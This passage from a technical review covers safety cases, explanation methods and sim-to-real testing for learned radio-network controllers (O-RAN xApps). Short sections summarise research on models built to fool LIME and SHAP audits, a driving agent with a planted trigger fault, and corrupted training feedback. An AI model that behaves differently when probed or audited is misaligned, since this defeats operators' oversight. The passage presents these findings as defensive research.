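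UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product but lets the maker choose the technology. The maker must track whether the claims in the safety case still hold in use and keep the case up to date. The standard is therefore more open to change than EASA's proposal, although every change needs an argument.

Medical device regulation offers a middle way. Since 2022, US law has let device makers ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan states what the maker may alter in a learned model and how it will test each new version, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. An operator that retrains its xApps every month could use a similar plan that fixes the tests and proofs required for each new policy.

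### A case for the slicing xApp

Suppose a port controls a crane remotely through the low-latency slice. The xApp uses a frozen policy to divide the cell's 50 PRBs twice a second, and a guard reserves at least eight for the crane's slice. The top claim could be that, within the stated operating domain, the xApp causes the crane to lose its control connection at most once a year. Tests of the policy would have to run for three years without such a loss to support this claim, so the argument has to rest mostly on other evidence.

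| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy gives the slice too few PRBs | The guard never passes fewer than eight | Test on all 35,802 commands | Another xApp changes the division afterwards |
| Eight PRBs are too few | Eight PRBs carry every command in time | Measurements in the port at the weakest permitted signal | Stacked containers block the signal |
| Measurements arrive late | The guard switches to a fixed division when reports are over a second old | Tests with delayed reports | Reports arrive on time but are wrong |
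| The xApp or the RIC stops | The base station keeps the last safe division | Tests that cut the E2 connection | A restart restores an old configuration |
| The crane loses its commands anyway | The crane stops by itself without dropping its load | The crane maker's own safety case | A swinging load hits someone after the stop |

None of this evidence concerns the neural network, so the operator could retrain the policy without rewriting the safety case. Explanations and proofs would still help show that the policy is worth running and rarely needs correcting. If the operator removed the guard, the safety case would depend much more on those explanations and proofs.

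The weakest part of the argument is the claim that eight PRBs are enough. A 4G PRB is 180 kHz wide, and the standard's transmission settings carry about 0.15 to 5.55 bits per second per hertz, depending on the signal. Eight PRBs therefore carry between 0.2 and 8 Mbit/s, before overheads. If the crane needs 1 Mbit/s, eight PRBs are plenty near the base station, but with the weakest signal it would need 37. The operator has to either exclude weak signals from the operating domain or raise the guard's minimum as the signal weakens. Measurements in the port would support either choice, but those taken in one afternoon would cover only one arrangement of containers.

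The table misses another defeater. The xApp also chooses the scheduler that divides PRBs among the users of a slice. The crane might share its slice with a few hundred handheld scanners. If the xApp then picks waterfilling, which favours users with good channels, the scanners could take nearly all of the eight PRBs while a stack of containers weakens the crane's signal. The guard would report no violation, because the slice would still have its minimum. The crane therefore needs a slice of its own, or the guard has to check the scheduler too.

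### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has for years objected to safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military patrol plane, supports her objection. The plane caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the case as a paperwork exercise.

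The Nimrod is a single, extreme example, so it cannot show how often safety cases mislead. But it is easy to make the same assumption about a learned controller that has performed well for months, and there is a lot of evidence to check. AMLAS produces 34 separate items of it, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied the method to emergency braking for pedestrians. Even careful documents contain mistakes. Imrie and colleagues number a collision as outcome 2 and arrival at the goal as outcome 3, then print a requirement that outcome 2 occur in at least 60% of missions and outcome 3 in at most 10%. Read literally, this requires the vehicle to crash in most missions. Their reported results make sense only if the two numbers are swapped, so this is probably a misprint, but a reader could easily miss a similar mistake that mattered in a file of 34 items.

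Some researchers hope to rely less on judgement by calculating how much confidence an assurance case deserves. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined these methods in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) considers whether such methods can cope with large cases.

Supporters of assurance cases reply that bias can be countered by having someone else look for faults. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who know the equipment write them, and calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system is safe. Defeaters also help counter bias, as does hiding the verification plan from the developers, which is part of AMLAS-RL. The delivery vehicle failed because a separate team chose to start it beside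 the obstacle. For the crane, the operator could ask the port's engineers to look for faults in the safety case, since they know where the containers go and have no stake in the xApp.

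## Are explanations accurate, and do they help the people who use them?

If the crane had no guard, its safety case would depend partly on explanations of the neural policy. Those explanations would have to match what the policy computes and help the engineers who read them make better decisions. An explanation can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. A decision tree with thousands of nodes may not help anyone, even if it copies the policy almost perfectly. Engineers may also find a short explanation of why the xApp moved some PRBs easy to use even though it is wrong.

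### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the original policy. When the explanation is a substitute policy, such as a decision tree, *ReShap* (2026) and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) define fidelity as the share of test states $S$ in which the substitute and the original choose the same action:

$$F=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[\pi_{\text{sub}}(s)=\pi(s)\big].$$

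The term in the sum is 1 when the actions match and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) points out that fidelity is separate from the quality of the model. A faithful explanation of a bad policy describes its bad decisions, which is what an engineer looking for faults needs.

A high score can hide a dangerous mistake. For example, engineers might test two trees on 1,000 states recorded from a cell, including 50 recorded while the cell was overloaded.

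| | Matches in 950 ordinary states | Matches in 50 overload states | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Tree B | 855 | 50 | 90.5% |

In an overload, the policy cuts the low-latency slice to 3 PRBs, but tree A predicts 12. An engineer who chose tree A for its higher fidelity would conclude that the crane keeps its connection during an overload. Tree B would have revealed the danger. Calculating fidelity separately for overloads exposes the problem, but only if the recorded states include overloads.

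Fidelity can also fall when conditions change. *xSRL* (2024) summarises an agent's behaviour as a graph. For one agent, the graph gave the correct action 63.4% of the time in normal operation and 42.8% of the time under attack.

Feature scores don't propose an action, so researchers test them by changing the inputs. The usual method, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to remove the features or states that the explanation ranks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. A large drop suggests that the explanation found something important. Basaran and Dressler, in *XAI-on-RAN*, do the reverse for a neural network that predicts a device's throughput on a 5G testbed. They keep the inputs with the highest scores, set the others to zero, and compute

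$$\Phi = 1-\frac{|\hat y_{\text{full}}-\hat y_{\text{top}}|}{|\hat y_{\text{full}}|}.$$

If the prediction is 50 Mbit/s with all inputs and 45 Mbit/s with only the top ones, $\Phi$ is 0.9. But zero is not a neutral value for every KPI. Setting the buffer to zero, for example, indicates to a controller that no data is waiting.

Basaran and Dressler also fitted linear models to three kinds of feature score and measured how well the models reproduced the predictor's output near each input. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the averages over five inputs were 0.62 for Integrated Gradients, 0.45 for attention weights and 0.33 for SHAP. SHAP had the lowest average, although they describe attention as the least faithful. They tested a predictor, and the order might be different for a control policy.

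### Stability and random weights

An explanation is stable if it stays nearly the same when an engineer repeats the calculation or changes the input slightly. LIME generates its altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same decision can give different scores. *Integrating Explainable AI for Energy Efficient Open Radio Access Networks* (2025) describes SHAP as more stable, but SHAP's stability depends on how many altered inputs it uses. On Basaran and Dressler's testbed, SHAP scores varied from run to run with 16 altered inputs. Using enough to stabilize the scores made the calculation too slow for live use.

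Stability doesn't establish accuracy, because a tool that attributed every decision to the buffer would be perfectly stable. Explanations should also change when the policy changes. Engineers can test this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and checking whether the explanations change.

*FAROS* (2026) reports this check for a slicing controller with three agents. The correlations between SHAP's input rankings before and after randomization were 0.80, 0.72 and 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Much of each ranking therefore depended little on what the agent had learned. *FAROS* treats its SHAP scores as descriptive only, and other studies of radio controllers could usefully do the same.

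### Counterfactual tests

A substitute can match a policy's actions while relying on different inputs. If a cell fills at six every evening, a policy that reacts to long buffers and a tree that uses the time of day will agree in every recorded state. They will choose different actions on the first evening when the crowd arrives late. A counterfactual test changes the supposed cause and checks whether the decision changes with it. An engineer could set the time input to six while the buffers are empty and see whether the policy still moves PRBs.

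In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) ran such tests on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a game's screen that most affect an agent's choice. They first collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used these maps as evidence. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with an experiment to check them.

Saliency maps for Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, highlighted a gap in the wall. This led to a popular claim that the agent had learned to aim the ball through the gap. When Atrey and colleagues moved the gap sideways, the highlighting grew stronger or weaker depending on the gap's position. In another game, Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, or replaced it with random numbers. Each intervention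 lowered the agent's reward by a different amount, but the highlighting hardly changed.

In Breakout, the saliency map may have been accurate, since an agent could respond to bricks in particular places without any notion of a tunnel. If so, people misinterpreted the map. The Amidar result is stronger evidence against the method because the map did not reflect changes that affected the agent's play. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by experiment.

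Such experiments need care in a radio network because KPIs depend on one another. An engineer who edits only the buffer reading may create a combination that would not occur in a real cell, such as a growing queue with no arriving traffic. It is better to change the traffic in a simulator and let all the KPIs update, just as Atrey and colleagues changed the game itself rather than editing the screen.

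### When explanation methods disagree

Engineers who distrust one explanation method can run several, but the results often conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, for instance about which features mattered most. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either picked one by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

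*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports large conflicts between explanation methods. In tests of six methods, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But Sarpong and Commey argue that many disagreements arise because the methods compute different quantities.

For example, a simple controller might give broadband 30 PRBs when the buffer is long and 20 when it is short, ignoring delay. In this cell, delay is high whenever the buffer is long and low whenever it is short, and each case occurs half the time. When the buffer is long, the allocation is 5 PRBs above the average of 25.

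| How SHAP fills in a missing input | Credit to buffer | Credit to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a value from the data, ignoring the known input | 5 | 0 |
| Draws a value consistent with the known input | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the first version, changing the delay reading never changes the output, so delay gets no credit. In the second, a high delay implies a long buffer and therefore 30 PRBs, so either input alone accounts for the whole increase, and the Shapley formula splits the credit between them. Both answers are correct, but an engineer who suspects a broken delay sensor needs the first, which shows that the controller never uses that sensor.

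In reinforcement learning, one must also choose what the scores explain. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes scores for the agent's action, for the return that follows, and for the agent's prediction of that return. If two schedulers both work well, signal quality might determine which one the xApp picks but hardly affect the return. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a set of scores.

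Stating the assumptions would explain many conflicts, but it would not show that a high score predicts what happens when someone changes the feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores with the measured effects of changing features inside a neural network. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, had extracted these features. SHAP's rankings disagreed with the measured effects, and most of the apparent links between them disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. The features were not inputs to a control policy, so the result is only a warning for radio controllers.

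The version that ignores the known inputs has another weakness: it runs the model on input combinations that never occur. In FAROS, the input with the highest SHAP score is a risk index that the controller calculates from two other inputs. Changing one of the three alone can pair a high risk index with readings that imply a low one, and the policy's response to that contradiction is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

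Someone could exploit this weakness. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models to mislead both methods. Such a model behaves one way on real data and another way on the artificial inputs that the explanation tool generates, so the scores don't show how it behaves in use. A closed xApp bought from a vendor could therefore favour one customer's slice and still pass an operator's audit based on feature scores. *SHLIME* (2025) looks for ways to counter these attacks.

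### Testing written explanations against the agent

Benchmarks for explaining reinforcement learning are fairly new. *XRL-Bench* (2024) offered a common platform for comparing methods. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested whole written answers like those an operator might get from a chatbot connected to explanation tools.

The researchers trained three agents with different rewards to play Crafter, a game of gathering materials and making tools. One agent seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. In each of 41 scenarios, a language model answers a question about an agent, such as why it is making a pickaxe instead of a sword. A second language model turns the answer into five predictions about what the agent would do if the situation were different. The researchers edit the game to match, run the agent, and count how many predictions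 come true.

| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of tool outputs | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model with a fixed sequence of steps | 17% | 0.99 |
| Same, after reflecting on its own answer | 18% | 0.96 |
| Same, after testing its claims on the agent | 46% | 0.97 |

The language model made the explanations much easier to read but no more accurate, and asking it to reconsider barely helped. Testing each doubtful claim did help. Suppose a draft explanation is that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. The system can remove the iron and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the system drops or rewrites the claim.

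The scoring somewhat favours this method because the scoring and the checking use the same kind of edit. Explanations are also tested on different predictions, so one that makes a few simple claims may face an easier test than one that describes a broad strategy. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against reading 46% as the share of true statements. Still, the best system's explanations led to more wrong predictions than right ones.

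### What people do with explanations

Some user studies test only whether people can read an explanation. The SILVER study, for instance, showed a decision tree to 30 people trained in reinforcement learning and asked them which action the tree would choose. A participant could answer every question correctly even if the tree misrepresented the neural network it was meant to explain.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations helped people understand the agent itself. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life quickly. They recruited 100 members of the public online. For each question, participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation, chose the agent's goal from the four, and rated their confidence. Each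 participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. Guessing would give 25% correct.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of answers given with confidence | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
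| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Participants did better than guessing on all four goals only when they used the videos. The reward forecasts worked well mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because only its forecasts included negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants were still confident in nearly half of their answers about the maps, and three quarters of those confident answers were wrong.

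People's opinions were also a poor guide to how well the explanations worked. They rated their understanding of the action descriptions at 3.50 out of 5, close to the 3.56 for the videos, though they did barely better than guessing with the descriptions. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, though their accuracy with these was second highest. A vendor's survey showing that operators find its explanations clear would therefore be weak evidence that the explanations work.

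The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much participants would have learned from the game alone. Its question also differs from an operator's, because an operator usually knows what reward the xApp received in training and wants to know whether the xApp has a fault.

Studies of fault-finding have had better results. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Matthew Olson and colleagues with a Space Invaders agent that could not see the position of its own ship. The explanations were altered game scenes that would have led the agent to act differently. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw these scenes.

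*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) planted faults in a simulated driving agent, including one that made it try to hit other cars after a certain trigger. Eight participants could search the agent's behaviour with queries, while five watched clips of its most important moments. Rachum and colleagues note that the clip group made more correct first guesses, and that the query group did better only after several rounds of checking. The study had only 13 participants, so these results are tentative at most.

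Explanations can also make people less careful. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people were worse at noticing a model's mistakes when the model was supposedly interpretable. That finding counts against readable policies as well as post-hoc explanations. Krishna and colleagues also cite work by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani on whether misleading explanations can persuade experts to deploy racially biased models. Both studies concerned predictions, where a person has time to think about each case.

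Brik and colleagues expect explanations to increase operators' trust in learned controllers. That helps only if operators trust good controllers more and bad ones less, but in the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants' confidence was mostly a poor indicator of whether they were right.

None of these studies recruited network engineers. Engineers know what a growing buffer means, so they would probably notice a nonsensical explanation more often than the public would. But they would read it during an incident, among alarms they may have reason to discount, as Nokia's engineers did during the Optus upgrade.

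### Repairs by the tools' own developers

The evidence from engineering is more favourable. SIA's explanations revealed real faults in a video controller's inputs and a scheduler's reward, so explanations can contain information useful to engineers.

However, the people who diagnosed these faults had developed the tool themselves, so they knew what its graphs could reveal. They didn't report how many leads went nowhere. No second team tried to diagnose the same controllers using only logs, source code and ordinary plots, and a careful reading of the code might have revealed the mismatched input lists just as quickly.

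The bitrate gains from EXPLORA's steering are not evidence that its explanations help people, because a program replaced the agent's actions and no person had to read or understand an explanation.

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can accept most of these criticisms. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other methods of debugging, validation and verification. The Crafter results support this approach, since testing the claims on the agent more than doubled the share of correct predictions. Defenders can also object that results from members of the public guessing an agent's goal in a minute are poor evidence of how an engineer would do with a simulator and a week to work.

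This supports using explanations for debugging, but not as evidence in the crane's safety case. If engineers confirm by experiment that the policy protects the crane's slice during a rush, the experiment is the evidence for that claim, and the explanation helped them choose what to test.

### An experiment with planted faults

Rachum and colleagues propose to measure usefulness by repairs. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, would plant a known fault in an agent and give a coding agent, itself a large language model, one explanation method to investigate with. The coding agent could use the method repeatedly, form new hypotheses, and retrain the faulty agent. The score depends on the performance $P$ of the repaired, broken and fault-free agents:

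$$\text{score}=\frac{P_{\text{repaired}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}}.$$

For example, a fault might reduce an agent's reward from 100 to 40. A repair that brings it back to 85 recovers 45 of the 60 lost points and scores 0.75. If the coding agent reaches 70 without an explanation, which scores 0.5, the explanation method gets credit only for the difference of 0.25. Another comparison group would receive a plain description of the fault, to show how much of the difficulty lies in fixing the fault rather than finding it.

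The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a traffic-light controller trained on quiet roads but used at rush hour. Both have counterparts in a radio cell. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They have good reason to include a group without explanations, because in an earlier benchmark, ALMANACS, no explanation method helped a language model predict another model's behaviour better than it could without one.

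EvalXRL is still a design without results, and an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person. To test whether explanations help people in O-RAN, researchers would have to randomly assign network engineers to diagnose xApps with or without them. Both groups would get the same logs, source code, simulator and time. The faults could include the two that SIA found, along with late measurements and a reward that neglects the low-latency slice. Some xApps should have no fault, so that engineers can't score well by reporting a fault every time. The researchers would record correct diagnoses, the time taken and the engineers' confidence.

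Such a trial is practical. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people without AI expertise to look for the causes of an agent's failures either with explanations (37 people) or without them (33 people). *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also supports including a group without explanations and compares objective measures for such studies.

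A study needs more engineers to detect a smaller effect. If explanations raised the share of correct diagnoses from 57% to 90%, as in the Space Invaders experiment, 27 engineers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 57% to 70% would take about 215 in each group. Few operators could spare that many, so each engineer would have to diagnose several faults.

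## Do results from simulators hold in a live network?

Engineers usually test explanations in simulators, and most of the evidence about guards, readable policies and proofs also comes from simulators or laboratories. SafeSlice controlled only a simulated cell, and DeRAN's live test used 14 phones indoors. A network at a port, with moving containers and hundreds of other users, may behave differently. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained and those in which it is used.

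### What each kind of test leaves out

| Setting | What is real | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Sometimes the recorded traffic | Protocol overheads, processing delays, equipment faults |
| Emulator with radio hardware | Radios and protocol software | Real surroundings and customers |
| Indoor testbed | Phones and radio waves | Distance, crowds, weather, other people's cells nearby |
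| Operator trial | Customers and commercial equipment | Rare events, other seasons, the cells nobody selected |
| Commercial service | Everything | A comparison with what would have happened otherwise |

Colosseum, where Fiandrino and colleagues ran their slicing agents, is an emulator with 128 servers, each paired with a programmable radio. The radios send real signals, but these pass through chips that use filters to imitate the fading and interference of a chosen place, such as the streets of Rome.

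The order in the table is only a rough guide, because a test can be realistic in one respect and not in another. For example, a simulator can reproduce real demand from recorded customer traffic, but the network's response to any action that nobody took during the recording is still an assumption.

### How the set-up changes the result

*PandORA* (2024) compares 23 learned xApps on Colosseum. They control a base station with 50 PRBs and six users, two in each slice. Here are the median results for five of them, with the discount factor $\gamma$ from training:

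| What the xApp controls | $\gamma$ | Broadband, Mbit/s | Machine-type packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBs and schedulers | 0.5 | 4.17 | 16 |
| Same, with 6.5 times the weight on machine-type traffic | 0.5 | 4.21 | 21 |
| PRBs only | 0.5 | 4.11 | 26 |
| PRBs only | 0.99 | 3.64 | 37 |
| Schedulers only | 0.99 | 2.13 | 25 |

All five agent designs used the same dataset and the same learning algorithm. The machine-type slice did more than twice as well under one design as under another, while broadband lost 13%. Multiplying the machine-type slice's weight by 6.5 had less effect than removing the agent's control over the schedulers.

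Throughput also depends on settings outside the policy. The xApp that controlled only schedulers achieved 2.02 Mbit/s when it received reports and acted every 250 milliseconds, and 4.03 Mbit/s when the interval was 100 milliseconds. An operator who lengthened this interval to reduce signalling could halve the throughput.

The researchers tested the xApps under distribution shift by moving them to a second location in the emulated city and letting some users move at 3 metres per second. *PandORA* concludes that the agents adapt well to unforeseen conditions. However, the test was mild because users at the new location were within 20 metres of the base station, compared with 50 metres in the training data, so their signals were probably stronger. The xApps were also not compared with an agent trained at the second location, so the results show that they kept working but not how much performance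 they lost by moving.

The tests also provide little evidence about the low-latency slice, which a crane would use. Its median buffer occupancy was zero in almost every experiment, but it carried at most 89 kbit/s per user, and the median could be zero even if there were long queues nearly half the time.

These xApps would give the low-latency slice at least five PRBs in any network. The researchers let them choose from only 16 ways of dividing the PRBs, all of which give the slice at least that many. Removing four of these options would raise the minimum to 11, but whether 11 PRBs are enough would still depend on the signal in the port.

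### Training for more than one network

Demirel, Wang and colleagues at Ericsson write in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025) that policies trained on data from one or a few cells often do badly in other cells. They want a single policy that an operator can use in thousands of cells without retraining, because maintaining a separate model for every cell would take a lot of work and the vendors who train the models may have no access to field data.

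Their main remedy is domain randomization, which varies the training conditions so widely that the policy cannot rely on the details of any one network. They tested it on link adaptation, which sets how densely data is packed into each transmission. Denser packing carries more data but fails more often when the signal is poor. In simulations with constant demand, the general policy achieved about 10% more throughput than the standard method, and about 20% more with fast-moving users. It also matched policies trained specifically for constant demand.

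The researchers acknowledge that randomization has its own problems. Ten possible values for each of six conditions give a million combinations to sample. Some are physically absurd, such as hundreds of users in a cell 100 metres across, and too much variety can make training unstable. The researchers also trained the policy in one set of simulations and tested it in another. If all the simulations omit the same effect, randomizing the rest doesn't help. Demirel and colleagues therefore propose to collect experience from many working base stations and train a shared policy on it centrally.

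Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and colleagues (2026), in *MORPH*, instead mix measured and simulated data. Their measurements come from OpenAirInterface, open-source software that runs the complete 5G protocol stack, including the signalling and retransmissions that simple simulators leave out. Three slicing agents learned from different estimates of throughput: one measured, one simulated, and one that averaged the two,

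$$R = \lambda\,\hat T_{\text{measured}} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat T_{\text{simulated}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

The researchers then tested all three agents on OpenAirInterface. In a factory scenario, the mixed agent had the lowest average delay in the low-latency slice and fewer SLA violations than the others, but it gave broadband less throughput. In a stadium scenario, it had the highest broadband throughput. It beat even the agent trained only on measurements from OpenAirInterface. A likely reason is that the measurements covered too few situations. The researchers measured throughput only with all 106 PRBs in use and scaled it down in proportion for smaller allocations, so an agent could not learn that overheads affect small allocations more.

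The evidence falls well short of a live network. OpenAirInterface ran without radio hardware, over a simulated channel without echoes. Only one device was active at a time, because running several would have overloaded the processor and distorted the measurements. The test therefore didn't include the competition between users that slicing controllers are meant to manage. The delay limit was 400 milliseconds, 40 times the limit in SafeSlice's training.

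### Real traffic with assumed responses

*FAROS*, by contrast, uses traffic from a commercial 4G network but calculates how service responds to each action using formulas whose coefficients are assumed rather than measured. Three agents each manage one cluster of traffic. At every step, an agent can raise or lower its resources by 10%, switch scheduler, do both, or change nothing. It receives a forecast of service quality eight steps ahead and a risk score based on recent conditions. A run-time guard then compares the agent's highest-ranked actions and forbids cutting resources when the forecast is poor or the risk is high.

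The researchers started each controller in the same 500 situations, chosen to be risky, and counted how often service recovered within ten steps.

| Controller | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Learned agents alone | 65.5% |
| Learned agents, cuts forbidden when risky | 80.9% |
| Full FAROS | 90.6% |
| Fixed threshold rule | 97.6% |

The threshold rule is a few lines long. It adds resources when the forecast or the risk score looks bad, and otherwise does nothing. *FAROS* reports that the rule scored higher and claims no advantage over it.

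The simulator probably overstates how well this rule works. Its three clusters don't share a fixed number of PRBs, so giving more to one doesn't leave fewer for the others. In a real cell with 50 PRBs, a rule that only ever adds would soon run out. The learned agents might then do better than the rule, but they might not, because they also trained without competition for PRBs.

Another check showed that a simulated reward can be misleading. When the researchers shuffled the forecasts so they no longer matched the situation, the average reward rose from 0.281 to 0.320, but recovery fell from 95.3% to 92.5%. The reward counts predicted quality, so a wrong but optimistic forecast can increase it.

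The researchers also ran the six commands in ns-3, a simulator that follows individual packets. As expected, adding 10% more PRBs reduced the average delay from 86 to 59 milliseconds, and removing 10% increased it to 119. But when they weighted each command's effect by how often FAROS issues it, the estimated throughput gain was only 0.01 Mbit/s on a base of 5.6, and the confidence interval included zero.

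*FAROS* calls for recalibrating the risk score under substantial distribution shift. This is necessary because the score depends on how far a cluster's PRBs and coding level (how densely transmissions pack data) are below their past averages. If new antennas raised the coding level everywhere by one standard deviation, every score would drop by 0.29 before a final rescaling. Fewer situations would then cross the fixed danger threshold, even if the slices were just as short of PRBs as before. Even without such a shift, the score and the forecast together gave warning of only 33% of the cases in which quality fell below its threshold within three steps, compared with 8% for the forecast alone. The researchers tested loads only between a quarter and one and a quarter times the recorded level, which may not cover surges such as a crowd leaving a stadium.

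### Frozen policies and learning in service

*PandORA* explains that O-RAN requires developers to train a model offline before deploying it, which keeps an agent's early mistakes out of the live network. But this rule leaves the operator with a dilemma once the network changes.

A frozen policy gradually becomes outdated as new buildings block signals, customers buy different phones, and another vendor's xApp is installed on the same RIC. Letting it keep learning in service means trying actions with unknown results on paying users. Some of *PandORA*'s agents chose a random action one time in ten during training. An xApp that did this in service, with four decisions a second, would average 24 random actions a minute.

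Ericsson dealt with this dilemma in two ways in its older live trials. The antenna-tilt agent in Málaga trained in a simulator and then kept learning from the live network, with a limit on exploration that engineers could set. In Switzerland, the agent did not learn from the live network because, by Ericsson's account, an emulator built from the operator's own network predicted the effect of power changes accurately enough. Engineers installed the power values the agent had found. The first round cut transmit power by 10% while throughput rose by 12%, and a second round gave up some of the throughput gain to cut power further.

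Predicting a slice's delay is harder than predicting signal strength, because delay depends on what users do next. For a slicing xApp, the safest course is probably to record its results in the live network, retrain a copy offline, and release the copy only after new tests. However, the records contain only the actions that the old policy took, so they provide little evidence of how other actions would have performed.

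An agent that learns in service is also vulnerable to anyone who can corrupt its feedback. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) reports a simulation in which deliberate interference with a slicing agent's feedback increased SLA violations, and the agent needed time to recover after the interference stopped. A frozen policy would not learn from corrupted feedback, but false measurements could still lead it to choose bad actions.

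### Conflicts between xApps

Most of these experiments run only one controller on the network. In a live network, an operator may run several xApps from different vendors with different goals, and these may be unsafe together even if each is safe alone.

Suppose a cell uses 25 of its 50 PRBs. An energy-saving xApp sees a half-empty cell and halves its transmit power. A load-balancing xApp sees the same half-empty cell and moves ten phones onto it from a crowded neighbour, expecting each to need two PRBs. The highest rate a channel can carry per hertz is

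$$\log_2\left(1+\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\right).$$

The new phones are at the edge of the cell, where the signal equalled the noise at the original power. Halving the power reduces their rate per PRB from 1 to 0.58, so they need 34 PRBs instead of 20. The phones already in the cell are close to the antenna, where the signal was 100 times the noise. They lose less, but now need 29 PRBs instead of 25. Together, the phones need 63 PRBs, but the cell has 50.

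A guard on the first xApp would have allowed the power cut because 25 PRBs of traffic still fitted. The second xApp's guard would then have allowed the phones to move, since 45 PRBs fitted at the old power. If the load balancer then sends the phones back, the cell looks half empty again and the cycle can restart.

In *O-RAN xApps Conflict Management using Graph Convolutional Networks*, Al Shami, Yan and Thepie Fapi (2025) distinguish direct, indirect and implicit conflicts between xApps. In a direct conflict, two xApps request different values for the same setting. In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that affect each other. In an implicit conflict, their goals clash in ways that appear only in the KPIs. The paper also reviews methods for resolving conflicts, including bargaining games, which choose a compromise value for a disputed setting, and training one model to do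 the work of several xApps.

Their own system, GRAPHICA, predicts conflicts and identifies the xApps responsible. It represents the network as zeros and ones that record whether each xApp is active and whether each setting or KPI has just changed. A graph neural network then classifies the situation. Its F1 score, which combines the share of conflicts found with the share of alarms that are correct, was above 98%.

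This score comes entirely from synthetic data, in which the researchers linked xApps, settings and KPIs at random. It shows that the neural network can recover the pattern used to generate the data. Detecting conflicts in a live cell would be harder, because KPIs such as bitrate change in almost every report, and GRAPHICA records a 1% power cut and a 50% cut in the same way. Conflicts made up at least 10% of the test data but may be much rarer in practice. If one interval in 1,000 contained a conflict, a detector that caught 98% of conflicts and raised a false alarm in 2% of ordinary intervals would produce about 20 false alarms for every real conflict.

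*PandORA* offers some evidence from an emulator that xApps can cooperate. One xApp divided the PRBs while three others each chose the scheduler for one slice, and broadband throughput stayed at 4.02 Mbit/s, close to the best single xApp. But the same team had trained all four, and no two controlled the same setting. Lu and colleagues warn that independently developed applications make the network non-stationary. A policy trained alone then runs in a network whose behaviour changes whenever another vendor updates its xApp.

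An operator can prevent direct conflicts by letting only one xApp control each setting. To catch the energy-saving conflict, the guard would have to check the combined configuration and predict the cell's load at the reduced power.

### What operators run

Operators and vendors announced several learned controllers in live networks in 2025 and 2026. All the results below are the companies' own.

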